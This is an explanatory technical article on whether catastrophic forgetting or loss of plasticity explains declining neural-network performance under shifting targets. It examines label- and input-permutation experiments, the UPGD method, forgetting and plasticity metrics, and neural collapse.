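# Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity as explanations of declining performance under shifting targets

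## What are a shifting target, forgetting and loss of plasticity?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights until its output for each input is close to a target, the output that counts as correct for that input. In the textbook case, the targets stay fixed throughout training, but often they change, sometimes once and sometimes thousands of times, while the inputs stay the same or nearly so. These are called shifting targets. A spam filter's targets shift when its users start to consider newsletters junk. Targets also shift for a program that learns a board game by estimating its chances of winning from each position, because the right estimate depends on how well the program plays from there, and that changes with practice.

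Networks that train on shifting targets often get worse as training goes on, or stop improving early. Two rival explanations are catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data overwrites what the network learned earlier, including things it could still use. In loss of plasticity, the network becomes less able to learn from new data. This is usually judged against a freshly initialised network, whose weights still have their random starting values. Either can produce the same fall in accuracy over training time.

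Forgetting and loss of plasticity call for opposite remedies. To limit forgetting, researchers freeze the parts of a network that learned an earlier task or penalise changes to the weights that matter for it, as van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning continually with representational drift*. To counter loss of plasticity, researchers add noise to the weights or apply a reset, which re-initialises some or all of the weights during training. A wrong diagnosis can therefore do damage. PackNet, which freezes neurons task by task, eventually has none left to train, as Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*. A reset can discard good features along with bad weights.

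### Features, a last layer and a gradient step

Much of the dispute depends on dividing the network into two parts. All the layers before the last compute a vector φ(x), the representation, from the input x. The entries of this vector are the features. The last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix W, so the network's output is f(x) = Wφ(x). In a classifier, each row of W gives the score for one class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

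Training consists of gradient steps. A loss L measures how far the output lies from the target, and each step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L, with a step size α setting how far. Take the squared-error loss L = ½‖Wφ(x) − y‖² and write e = Wφ(x) − y for the error. The step changes the last layer by

W ← W − α e φ(x)ᵀ

while backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer, passes the signal Wᵀe down to the earlier layers and changes the features as well.

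Suppose the target now jumps from y to y′, and the features φ would suit the new target as well as they suited the old one. The error is still large because the last layer, W, encodes the old target. Changing W alone would fix this, but the same step also changes the features, because the update is computed the same way whether W alone could fix the error or new features are needed.

### Learning from a stream

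Many of the relevant experiments use streaming learning, which Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) define in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. At each step, the network receives an input, makes a prediction, and then receives the target. It takes one gradient step on that example before discarding the example. The rule that links inputs to targets stays constant for a while, then changes without notice. Each constant stretch counts as a task.

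Online accuracy is a network's accuracy on each example as it arrives, before the network trains on it. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) computes it for each task as the number of correct predictions during training divided by the number of examples in the task.

Elsayed and Mahmood argue that online accuracy can detect forgetting, because losing useful features affects later learning. The usual test, which checks whether the network still gets old examples right, doesn't suit a stream with shifting targets, since the old task may never return and the old answers would now be wrong. As an invented example, suppose each task lasts 2,500 examples and a network scores 10% until it has adapted and 80% from then on. If it has to rebuild its features after every change, and this takes 1,000 examples, its online accuracy over the task is 52%.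 If it kept the features and needs only 200 examples to refit the last layer, its online accuracy is 74%. A network that also improved its features from one task to the next would score higher still.

Elsayed and Mahmood measure forgetting as the drop in average online accuracy from one window of the stream to the next, F = Aₖ − Aₖ₊₁. They assume that features from one task stay relevant to later ones and that all tasks are equally hard. Even when both assumptions hold, F can be misleading. A network that relearns its features from scratch after each change, always at the same speed, has a flat accuracy curve and scores F = 0, although it forgets those features every time. A network that is losing plasticity has a falling curve and a positive F, although it may have had no useful features to forget. Online accuracy can therefore reveal forgetting only when something else rules out loss of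 plasticity.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the stability-plasticity dilemma

Catastrophic forgetting came to light in psychology, where researchers were using small neural networks as models of human memory. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly, and then on the 17 facts that involve two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that within one to five rounds of training on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round at zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in a range of other networks in 1990. French attributes it to the single set of weights that holds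 all of a network's knowledge, which is also what lets the network generalise.

Some of this forgetting was superficial. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material and often found that a network which seemed to have lost everything could recover it very quickly, though later work found cases where it could not. Under shifting targets, then, wrong answers on old examples may mean that the network has lost the features, or only that its last layer has changed.

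For the same reason, the word "forgetting" has two meanings in this literature. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, use it for poor performance on old examples that do not come up again. When the target has shifted, poor performance by the old standard is desirable. Forgetting is harmful when it removes features that are also needed for the new target, and the forgetting explanation of declining performance depends on this second meaning.

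The tension between keeping and changing has an older name, the stability-plasticity dilemma. Authors usually credit it to a 1987 paper by Carpenter and Grossberg, but the pair had already published it a year earlier in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) wrote that a recognition system has to be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, yet stay stable when events are irrelevant or often repeated. They proposed a design with two interacting subsystems, one that refines the codes for familiar patterns and one that detects novelty and triggers the search for a new code.

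Most later work studied one side of the dilemma at a time. Around 2000, psychologists modelling why people process early-learned words faster found that their networks also did better on items introduced early in training, an effect they called entrenchment. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) place entrenchment and catastrophic forgetting at two ends of one continuum and complain that the two had become separate fields. Their evidence comes from networks of sigmoid units, whose output flattens out near 0 and 1, so a unit stuck there passes back almost no error. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope in the update rule made the entrenchment effect disappear. Without the constant, the effect returned, and forgetting was much milder once the weights had become entrenched. This is an early sign that reducing one failure can worsen the other, but the mechanism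 does not directly apply to most modern networks, which avoid sigmoid units in their hidden layers.

### Loss of plasticity and its two senses

Declining performance alone does not establish loss of plasticity, since the tasks may be getting harder. Dohare and colleagues trained an image classifier on five classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, then ten, then fifteen, up to all hundred. Because accuracy has to fall as classes are added, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes at each stage. The incrementally trained network did better than the new one at first, but worse after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

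Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this comparison into a general definition. Take a network with weights θ from earlier training and a fresh one with random weights θ₀. Train both on the current task with the same optimiser O, and let c be the loss that remains. Then

loss of plasticity = c(O(θ)) − c(O(θ₀))

and a positive value means that the history did harm. Elsayed and Mahmood need a measure that works inside a stream, with no second network, and compare the loss on a single example before and after the step that trains on it. If a step cuts the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, the network's plasticity on that example is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. A step that makes no progress scores zero. This measure registers whether the network can still move towards a target, and is silent on whether it would do so faster with a different past.

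Loss of plasticity has two senses, depending on whether the remaining loss c is measured on the examples the network trained on or on new ones. In the first, the network fits new training data less well than before, or cannot fit it at all. In the second, it fits the training data perfectly but does worse on unseen examples than a fresh network would. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, call these loss of trainability and loss of generalizability. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use "primacy bias" for cases where early data harm later generalisation. Berariu and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which a network reaches the same performance but needs more data.

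In their own experiment, a network generalised poorly even though it had no trouble fitting its training data. They trained an 18-layer network on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the whole set. It ended with lower test accuracy than a network trained on the whole set from the start. When they used the common optimiser Adam, five to ten passes over the first half were enough to produce the gap. No label changed at any point, so such a gap can arise without a shifting target.

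A network that cannot update effectively will not generalise to new data either, but *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) observes that a network can keep updating and still fail to transfer its gains. An experiment that measures only one of these failures can miss the other.

### The kinds of change

Label permutation renames whole classes. For example, every picture of a cat might change from label 3 to label 7, and every truck from 7 to 0, but pictures that shared a label still share one. In principle, the network can adapt by reordering the rows of its last layer. *Learning to Forget* (2026) draws a new permutation every 2,500 steps, 2,000 times, on a dataset of handwritten characters. It describes the features as useful throughout, while the mapping from features to classes has to be relearned. Experiments like this are the main evidence for forgetting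 as an explanation of declining performance.

Random relabelling draws a new label for each image separately, so two cats may get different labels and a cat and a truck may share one. General features of cats no longer help, and the network has to memorise the images one by one. Its predictions on images it has not yet seen under the new labels can be no better than chance, which makes online accuracy useless for a single pass through the data. Experimenters therefore let the network see each image many times before the labels change again, and *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports accuracy on the training images, which measures only how well the network fits them.

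Authors do not use the names of these two changes consistently. For example, *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) describes a "random label" experiment on handwritten digits as shuffling the labels. It is worth checking whether whole classes or single images changed labels, because the two make very different demands on the features.

Regression targets, which are numbers rather than classes, can drift. If a network estimates house prices from photographs, the target for the same photograph might be 300,000 one year and 320,000 the next. Klein and colleagues describe a benchmark whose targets have a large average value and oscillate, to imitate conditions in reinforcement learning. Class labels can also change gradually. Liu and Mou gradually turn each old label into a uniform distribution over all classes, then gradually turn that into the new label. They find much less loss of plasticity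 than when labels switch suddenly.

Input permutation, by contrast, shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way and leaves the labels alone, so a 4 is still labelled 4 but looks like noise. Elsayed and Mahmood treat the old features as irrelevant after each shuffle, and so attribute any decline on this problem purely to loss of plasticity. That is a little too strong for a fully connected network, where rearranging the first layer's weights would undo the shuffle and leave all the layers above it usable. Gradient steps may never find that rearrangement, though, and changing the last layer alone would not be enough.

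Bootstrapped targets come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a new state s′. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and in many agents a neural network computes it. No one supplies the correct values. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent builds its own target from the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the next state:

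y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The target is called bootstrapped because it includes the network's own predictions, so it changes whenever Q does. With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and a best next value of 10, the target is 10. If training on a different state raises that next value to 12, the target for the original state and action becomes 11.8, even though the state, action and reward are the same. Many agents compute y from an older copy of the network, called a target network, so that y changes less often.

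The inputs also change, because an agent that plays better reaches states it had not seen before. Even in an unchanging environment, both the data and the targets therefore shift, with no marked boundary between tasks. Dohare and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to learn is also entangled with its ability to gather informative data. If its score falls, the cause may be the network or the data that the worsening agent now collects.

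## Why might a shifting target be mainly a forgetting problem?

The best case for forgetting as an explanation is label permutation, in which classes swap labels while the images stay the same. Elsayed and Mahmood argue that because the images do not change, features that told the classes apart before the swap still do so afterwards, and the network can adapt by changing only its last layer. A network that keeps its features can refine them during each task, so its online accuracy should rise from task to task. If accuracy does not rise, they conclude, the network must be forgetting its features and relearning them after every swap.

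Their opening example fits this account. They trained a network with Adam on a stream of EMNIST images (handwritten digits and letters in 47 classes) and permuted the labels every 2,500 examples. Online accuracy stayed low and hardly improved. Accuracy on 250 held-out images, measured at the end of each task using that task's labels, followed the same pattern.

For contrast, they shuffled the pixels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every 60,000 examples for 15 million steps. By their account, loss of plasticity is the only one of the two problems that arises on this stream. They trained one network continually and restarted another from fresh weights on every task. The restarted network's accuracy stayed level, so the tasks were not getting harder. The continually trained network learned more slowly as tasks went by and ended up much worse than the restarted one.

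Elsayed and Mahmood call forgetting the major issue on only one of their test streams, label-permuted CIFAR-10. They find both forgetting and loss of plasticity on label-permuted EMNIST and label-permuted mini-ImageNet (photographs in 100 classes), and only loss of plasticity on input-permuted MNIST. They do not test random relabelling. All their streams switch abruptly between stable tasks, and they leave harder-to-detect changes to future work. For reinforcement learning, they suggest only that both failures may occur.

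### Where the argument is open to doubt

Under label permutation, the new task is the old one with the classes renamed, so features that suited the old labels almost certainly suit the new ones. It follows that changing the last layer is enough, provided the new target is related to the old one in the right way. The weak step in the argument is the last one, which infers that the network forgets its features from the fact that accuracy does not rise.

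Accuracy could also stay flat because the features have stopped improving, or because the last layer takes most of each task to catch up. Even a network that is losing plasticity could have flat accuracy, if improving features made up for the loss. A comparison with a network restarted on every task would have helped here. If the continually trained network only matched the restarted one, it would be carrying nothing useful from task to task, and if it did worse, its earlier training would be hurting it. Elsayed and Mahmood describe this comparison for the shuffled pixels but not for the permuted labels.

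A small regression problem in Elsayed and Mahmood's appendix isolates the issue more cleanly. The input is 16 random numbers, and the target is the average of two of them, with its sign flipped every 200 steps. Once a network has found the right two inputs, it only needs to reverse the sign of its last layer after each flip. They used a network with no non-linear units, so any trouble would arise in a very simple system. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic update rule without Adam's adjustments, the error still grew as the flips went on. They take this as evidence that SGD relearns its features after each flip instead of reusing them.

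Relearning at a constant speed would keep the error constant across tasks, though. A rising error means that relearning is getting slower, or that the network starts each task from a worse position. In the companion problem, where the two relevant inputs change instead of the sign, the weights leaving the last hidden layer shrank over time. Small weights there weaken the error signal Wᵀe that reaches the earlier layers, so those layers learn more slowly. This shrinkage is reported only for the problem with changing inputs. If it also occurs under sign flips, the forgetting account would need loss of plasticity to explain the decline.

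There is also evidence that networks retain more than their accuracy suggests. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) trained an image network on five classes from CIFAR-100, then on a series of distractor tasks with other classes and shuffled pixels. Accuracy on the original five classes collapsed, but the network recovered much of it after one more pass over the original data. The accuracy it could recover this way declined only slowly as the distractor tasks accumulated. This shows that a network can fail completely on old material while keeping most of the features for it. The experiment does not directly test label permutation, because the labels of the original images never changed and each task ran until the network had converged.

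### A training rule that protects useful weights

If forgetting is what holds the network back, protecting useful weights should make its accuracy rise. Elsayed and Mahmood designed a training rule to do this and named it utility-based perturbed gradient descent, or UPGD. The utility of a weight w is the amount by which the loss would rise if the weight were zero:

U = L(w = 0) − L(w)

A weight that the network relies on has a positive utility, and a weight that makes the current prediction worse has a negative one. Computing U exactly would take an extra pass through the network for every weight, so they approximate it from the derivatives of the loss at the current weight:

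U ≈ −(∂L/∂w) w + ½ (∂²L/∂w²) w²

The main experiments use only the first term, because the rival methods also use only first derivatives. In an invented example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has an approximate utility of 0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1. The approximation is rough, and on a small test network it ranked weights less and less accurately once learning had levelled off.

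UPGD averages U over recent examples, divides the average by the largest utility η in the network, and passes the result through a sigmoid function φ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The scaled utility is Ū = φ(U/η), and the update is

w ← w − α (∂L/∂w + ξ)(1 − Ū)

where ξ is random noise. The factor 1 − Ū acts as a gate. A useful weight receives a small share of both the gradient and the noise, which is meant to prevent forgetting. A useless weight receives a larger share, and the noise can move it even when its gradient has vanished, which is meant to preserve plasticity. The version in most of the experiments, UPGD-W, also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

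The gate protects useful weights only mildly. A scaled utility of 1 would freeze a weight, but scaled utility is the sigmoid of U/η, and U/η is at most 1, so scaled utility is at most about 0.73. The most useful weight in the network therefore has a gate of 0.27, compared with 0.5 for a weight of no use, and still moves a little over half as fast. The utility average also covers only a short period, roughly the last ten examples of a 2,500-example task in the best settings for EMNIST and mini-ImageNet. The gate therefore slows changes to the weights that are reducing the loss now, and doesn't reflect which weights were useful for tasks long past.

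To separate the two functions of the gate, Elsayed and Mahmood also ran a non-protecting variant:

w ← w − α [∂L/∂w + ξ(1 − Ū)]

In this variant, the gate still controls the noise, but every weight receives its full gradient. If UPGD works mainly by keeping weights adaptable, the variant should do about as well. If it works by stopping the gradient from overwriting useful weights, the variant should do worse when the old features are worth keeping.

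### Four streams of a million examples

The main comparison uses four streams, each a million examples long.

| Stream | Classes | What changes | Number of tasks | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-permuted MNIST | 10 | Pixel order, every 5,000 steps | 200 | Fully connected, hidden layers of 300 and 150 units |
| Label-permuted CIFAR-10 | 10 | Class names, every 2,500 steps | 400 | Small convolutional network |
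| Label-permuted EMNIST | 47 | Class names, every 2,500 steps | 400 | Fully connected, hidden layers of 300 and 150 units |
| Label-permuted mini-ImageNet | 100 | Class names, every 2,500 steps | 400 | Fully connected layers on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 |

Elsayed and Mahmood tuned every method separately on each stream and averaged the results over 20 runs, or 10 for CIFAR-10. Several of the rivals came from earlier work on forgetting and had to be adapted to a stream without task boundaries. One is a streaming form of elastic weight consolidation (S-EWC). It keeps a running average w̄ of each weight and pulls the weight back towards it, more strongly for weights with a high importance Ω:

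w ← w − α [∂L/∂w + κ Ω (w − w̄)]

The constant κ sets the strength of the pull, and Ω comes from a running average of squared gradients. Two similar methods, S-MAS and S-SI, estimate importance differently, and a fourth, S-RWalk, is derived from a method meant to address both failures. Shrink and Perturb targets only loss of plasticity, and it shrinks and adds noise to all weights. The comparison also included AdamW (Adam with weight decay), SGD with weight decay, and SGD with noise.

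On input-permuted MNIST, accuracy kept falling for methods that address only forgetting, such as S-EWC. Shrink and Perturb, UPGD-W and its non-protecting variant kept their accuracy, while S-RWalk did not. Protecting against forgetting helped little here, which fits the view that the old features no longer matter. Consistent with this, the share of units with zero output grew and the number of non-zero gradients fell substantially for every method except the three that kept their accuracy.

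On label-permuted CIFAR-10, every method improved over the 400 tasks. Methods without protection against forgetting, such as AdamW, levelled off slightly above 40% accuracy, while methods with it kept improving. Most methods also showed no loss of plasticity by Elsayed and Mahmood's measure. They conclude that forgetting is the major issue on this stream, and it is their clearest case. Since no method's accuracy declined, forgetting here explains why the unprotected methods levelled off at a lower accuracy, not a fall in performance.

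On EMNIST, only UPGD-W, S-EWC and S-MAS kept improving, while all the other methods got worse over time or struggled. S-RWalk, which had coped well with CIFAR-10, struggled. Most learners lost plasticity here, so Elsayed and Mahmood use the stream to study how forgetting and loss of plasticity interact. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2023), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, describes the accuracy of Shrink and Perturb and of non-protecting UPGD as slowly going down, while SGD and Adam with weight decay degrade.

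On mini-ImageNet, the methods that address forgetting did best, and the methods that address only plasticity held steady at a lower level.

### Do fewer classes mean less loss of plasticity?

Elsayed and Mahmood offer a hypothesis for why EMNIST shows loss of plasticity and CIFAR-10 does not. With ten classes, a class has a 10% chance of keeping its label after a random permutation. With 47 classes the chance is about 2%, and with 100 it is 1%. With more classes, a larger share of the labels changes, which should cause more loss of plasticity.

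This may be right, but the experiments do not isolate it. The share of classes that change name is 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on EMNIST, a small difference for such different outcomes. The two streams also use different images and types of network. Having more classes also leaves fewer examples of each, since a task of 2,500 examples contains 250 per class on CIFAR-10, 53 on EMNIST and 25 on mini-ImageNet. The last layer then has more rows to relearn from fewer examples per class, so a slow last layer would produce a similar pattern.

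For support they cite Lesort and colleagues, whose experiment does not test the hypothesis directly. Lesort and colleagues trained networks on a thousand two-class tasks and varied the size of the pool from which they drew the classes. With a larger pool, each class came back less often and the network accumulated knowledge more slowly. But each image kept the same label throughout, and they measured what the network retained, not how well it could still learn. A direct test would permute the labels of 10, 20 and 50 classes from the same dataset, with the same network and the same number of examples per class.

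In the 2023 version, Elsayed and Mahmood say they chose EMNIST because a label-permuted MNIST stream was so easy that all methods reached very high accuracy. MNIST is thus another ten-class problem that caused little trouble, but it is also the easiest dataset of the group, so this result can't show whether the methods did well because there were few classes or because the images were easy.

### Does protection explain the improvement?

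The best evidence for the forgetting account is the comparison between UPGD-W and its non-protecting variant, which keeps the noise and weight decay but doesn't slow gradient updates to useful weights. The two did nearly equally well on input-permuted MNIST. On label-permuted EMNIST, UPGD-W kept improving while the variant declined, and on CIFAR-10 both improved but UPGD-W improved more. So the gain came from slowing those updates, and it appeared where the old features were reusable.

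Elsayed and Mahmood's ablation of UPGD-W, which added and removed its parts one at a time, supports the same reading. On all three label-permuted streams, plain SGD with only the utility gate improved continually, and noise and weight decay made no significant difference. On input-permuted MNIST, the gate by itself only stopped the decline, and adding noise and weight decay improved both accuracy and plasticity. The best noise settings follow the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on input-permuted MNIST, 0.001 on EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, and zero on CIFAR-10. UPGD's success on CIFAR-10 therefore did not depend on the noise, which was meant to preserve plasticity.

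A network may not need to protect useful weights to improve. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) tested a much simpler rule on the same MNIST, EMNIST and mini-ImageNet streams. After each step, they clipped any weight outside a fixed range around zero, set by the range of the initial weights, regardless of whether the weight was useful. On both label-permuted streams, this was the only method they compared that kept improving. It outperformed Shrink and Perturb and a method that pulls weights towards their starting values.

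Elsayed and colleagues think clipping probably works because it does not pull the weights towards any particular point, so it leaves useful weights inside the range untouched. If so, clipping helps by not causing forgetting. But they introduced it to stop weights from growing so large that further training can hardly change them, which is a form of lost plasticity. The result fits either explanation, and they describe the two failures as "intertwined" on these streams. Rising accuracy under label permutation therefore shows that a method has dealt with whatever was holding the network back, but not whether that was forgetting or loss of plasticity.

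### What could the mini-ImageNet network forget?

The mini-ImageNet result needs separate caution because the images first pass through ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the source of mini-ImageNet. ResNet-50's weights stay fixed throughout. Only the small fully connected network on top learns, so label permutation cannot damage most of the representation. Any forgetting must happen in the hidden layers between the ResNet-50 output and the last layer.

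The methods that guard against forgetting still did best, so those few layers seem to hold something worth protecting. Yet a network with such good fixed features should be able to follow new labels easily, and methods like Shrink and Perturb did worse. One explanation is that the trainable hidden layers kept overwriting useful combinations of the fixed features. Another is that the last layer was slow to relearn 100 classes from about 25 examples each. A single trainable layer placed directly on the ResNet-50 output would have no hidden features to lose, so comparing it with the full network would show how much of the trouble came from the hidden layers. Elsayed and Mahmood did not include one in their comparison. The last layer may also cause more of the problem than they assume. *Learning to Forget* found that weight decay on the last layer alone removed much of the problem on label-permuted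 EMNIST.

### Testing the forgetting metric

The sign of the change in online accuracy carries much of the weight in these results, since Elsayed and Mahmood turn it into their measure of forgetting. Summed over all T windows of the stream, the differences between neighbouring windows cancel except for the first and the last:

F = Σ (Aₖ − Aₖ₊₁) = A₁ − A_T

Here Aₖ is the average online accuracy in window k, and each window spans two tasks. A positive F is supposed to indicate forgetting.

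The idea for A₁ − A_T comes from a metric in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022). De Lange and colleagues keep a test set for every task, test the network on all of them repeatedly during training, and record the largest drop in accuracy on the same test set within a given window. A drop means that the network can no longer do something it could do before. A₁ − A_T instead compares accuracy on two different tasks, and the network is never tested on old material.

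F assumes that features are reusable and that tasks are equally hard. Both assumptions hold under label permutation, because the images and the groups they fall into never change. Elsayed and Mahmood themselves say that input-permuted MNIST breaks the assumption about features. A network that gets steadily worse on that stream has a positive F, even though they think it has no useful features to forget.

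The metric can also mislead on the streams it was made for. The network starts the first window with random weights, so A₁ includes its initial learning. Suppose its accuracy is 30% in the first window, climbs to 60%, and then sinks to 45% by the end. F is −15 percentage points, which counts as improvement, although the network has lost a quarter of its best accuracy. On CIFAR-10 every method improved, so F is always negative and, by the stated rule, no method forgets. Elsayed and Mahmood nonetheless call forgetting the major issue there, because some methods improved much more than others. That is a sensible reading of the curves, but it relies on comparing methods, not on the sign of F.

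### Testing the plasticity metric

Written out in full, the one-example measure of plasticity is

p(Z) = max(1 − L(W†, Z) / max(L(W, Z), ε), 0)

W is all the weights before the training step on example Z, W† is the weights after it, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average of p over a window is p̄, and the overall loss of plasticity is p̄₁ − p̄_T. Elsayed and Mahmood start these windows at step 500,000, halfway through the stream, but start the windows for F at the first example. The two metrics therefore cover different stretches of training, and the plasticity result leaves out any loss in the first half million steps.

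They present p as a normalised form of an earlier definition. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define plasticity as

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

where b is a baseline loss, θ* are the weights after an optimiser has trained the network on a new target, and the average runs over many randomly generated targets. In their experiments the optimiser ran for 2,000 steps on each new target, over a large set of stored inputs. The one-example version is far cheaper and needs no artificial targets. In exchange, it registers only whether one step helps on the example that produced it. A network could score well on p and still undo, with each step, what it learned from the previous one.

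The size of p also depends on things other than the ability to learn. Consider the squared-error loss and an update to the last layer alone. A step multiplies the error by 1 − α‖φ‖², where ‖φ‖² is the squared length of the feature vector, and the loss by the square of that factor. For any step that does not overshoot so far that the loss grows, this gives

p = 1 − (1 − α‖φ‖²)²

With a step size of 0.01, p rises from 0.19 to 0.75 as ‖φ‖² grows from 10 to 50, so p can increase just because the features get larger.

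The classification streams use the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes on examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. This means that p, the fraction of an example's loss that one update removes, also depends on the network's confidence. For a two-class classifier with a single logit, where only the last layer is updated and α‖φ‖² is 0.5, p is about 0.17 on an example to which the network gives even odds, but about 0.005 on one that it already gets right with 99% confidence. A network can therefore appear to lose plasticity because it is getting better at its task.

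This effect evidently did not dominate on input-permuted MNIST. Elsayed and Mahmood found a strong positive correlation there between a method's average plasticity and its accuracy over the last 100 tasks, as one would expect if loss of plasticity is the only problem on that stream. On EMNIST most methods lost both accuracy and plasticity, and growing confidence in correct answers cannot explain a drop in p for a network that gives fewer correct answers. It is therefore fairly certain that EMNIST involves loss of plasticity. It is harder to say how much of the decline is due to forgetting, because A₁ − A_T rises with either failure. In the 2023 version, Elsayed and Mahmood acknowledge that separating the two is "challenging", since it is unclear how to build a network that does not lose plasticity.

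## When can the last layer alone follow a new target?

The forgetting account assumes that a network can follow renamed labels by changing only its last layer. We can use linear algebra to work out exactly when this is true.

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of N training examples. Let Y be the matrix of their targets, where each row has a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The last layer W now has one column per class (the transpose of its earlier form), so ΦW gives the network's outputs for all N examples. Suppose the network fits the old targets exactly, so that ΦW = Y.

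A label permutation reorders the columns of Y. Multiplying Y on the right by a permutation matrix P does the same thing, so the new targets are YP, and

Φ(WP) = (ΦW)P = YP

The last layer WP, which is the old last layer with its columns reordered, therefore fits the new targets exactly with the same features. By the same argument, WM fits the target YM for any matrix M, so the last layer can also follow a target that doubles, changes sign or merges two classes into one.

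In general, the last layer can match a new target Y′ exactly if and only if every column of Y′ lies in the column span of Φ, the set of all weighted sums of Φ's columns. This is because each column of ΦW′ is such a weighted sum, whatever last layer W′ one chooses. If the feature vectors of the N examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the last layer can match any target exactly. This requires at least as many features as examples.

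### Four images

For example, four images might have the feature vectors (1,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,1) and the labels A, A, B and B. A last layer that uses the first feature as the score for A and the second as the score for B classifies all four correctly. If the new task swaps the two labels, swapping the two columns of W solves it.

Now let the new labels be A, B, A, B. The first two images have identical features, so any last layer gives them the same prediction, and one of the two predictions is wrong. The same is true of the other two images. No last layer can get more than 50% right, because the layers below have discarded the differences within each pair.

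Small differences between the vectors would change this. Suppose the four vectors are (1, 0, 0.14, 0), (1, 0, −0.14, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0.14) and (0, 1, 0, −0.14). They are linearly independent, so the last layer can fit any labels. To fit A, B, A, B, the weights on the two small features must be about 3.6 in the score for A and about −3.6 in the score for B.

### Neural collapse

Real networks can come close to the first version of this example. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven datasets and kept training them long after they classified nearly every training image correctly. In this late phase, the feature vectors of each class converged to their mean, and the class means spread out until they were equally long and separated by equal angles. Papyan and colleagues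 call this neural collapse.

Collapse does no harm under label permutation, because the classes stay well separated and only their labels change. It is close to the worst case under random relabelling. Suppose a network has fully collapsed 2,048 images into ten classes of about 205 each, and every image then gets a new random label. The last layer must give all the images in an old class the same prediction, so the best it can do is predict each old class's most common new label. This gives about 13% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

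Collapse can happen even when the old classes are meaningless. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports it in large networks trained on randomly generated labels. In the paper's simplified model, where feature vectors can take any value but are penalised for their size, all examples of a class share one feature vector at the lowest loss. Fitting one set of random labels therefore pushes together the feature vectors of images that the next set will probably put in different classes.

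However, full collapse takes a lot of training. Papyan and colleagues made 350 passes over most of their datasets, while in the label-permutation streams described earlier, the network trains on 2,500 examples per task, once each. Partial collapse leaves small differences within each class, like the 0.14 in the example. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed, but they tested on the same classes they trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse went with worse test performance, including when the features were used for a new task.

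### Can permuting the last layer solve random labels?

Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, which traces loss of plasticity to increasingly unequal singular values in the weight matrices, state that a network can solve random-label tasks exactly by keeping its representation and permuting its last layer. This is true if each new task keeps the same groups of images and only changes which label each group gets. But they describe fixing 2,048 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, giving each a random label from ten, and randomly reassigning the labels for every new task. The chance that a reassignment keeps the same groups is 10!/10²⁰⁴⁸, less than one in 10²⁰⁴¹.

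The statement would also be true if the features of all the images were linearly independent, but the networks are too narrow for that. They have 256 features before the last layer, so with a constant term they span at most 257 of 2,048 dimensions. If the features are unrelated to the new labels, the best linear fit captures only about an eighth of the variation in the new targets. In the ImageNet version, with 16,384 images and 512 features, it captures about 3%.

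Classifying an image correctly is easier than matching its target exactly, because the right class only needs the highest score. With two classes and features in no special arrangement, a last layer can usually fit random labels for up to about twice as many images as there are features, but it can almost never fit many more. This limit rises with the number of classes, so the number of features alone does not rule out perfect accuracy. But features that have started to collapse around the old labels are poorly suited to fitting new ones.

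Earlier training can still help with random labels because the same images return in every task, and a feature that distinguishes one photograph from similar ones is useful under any labelling. Kastner and colleagues found that periodically resetting the network did worst on streams that were too hard to fit within a single task, such as random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This suggests that without resets, the networks carried something useful from task to task, which cannot have been the old grouping of the images.

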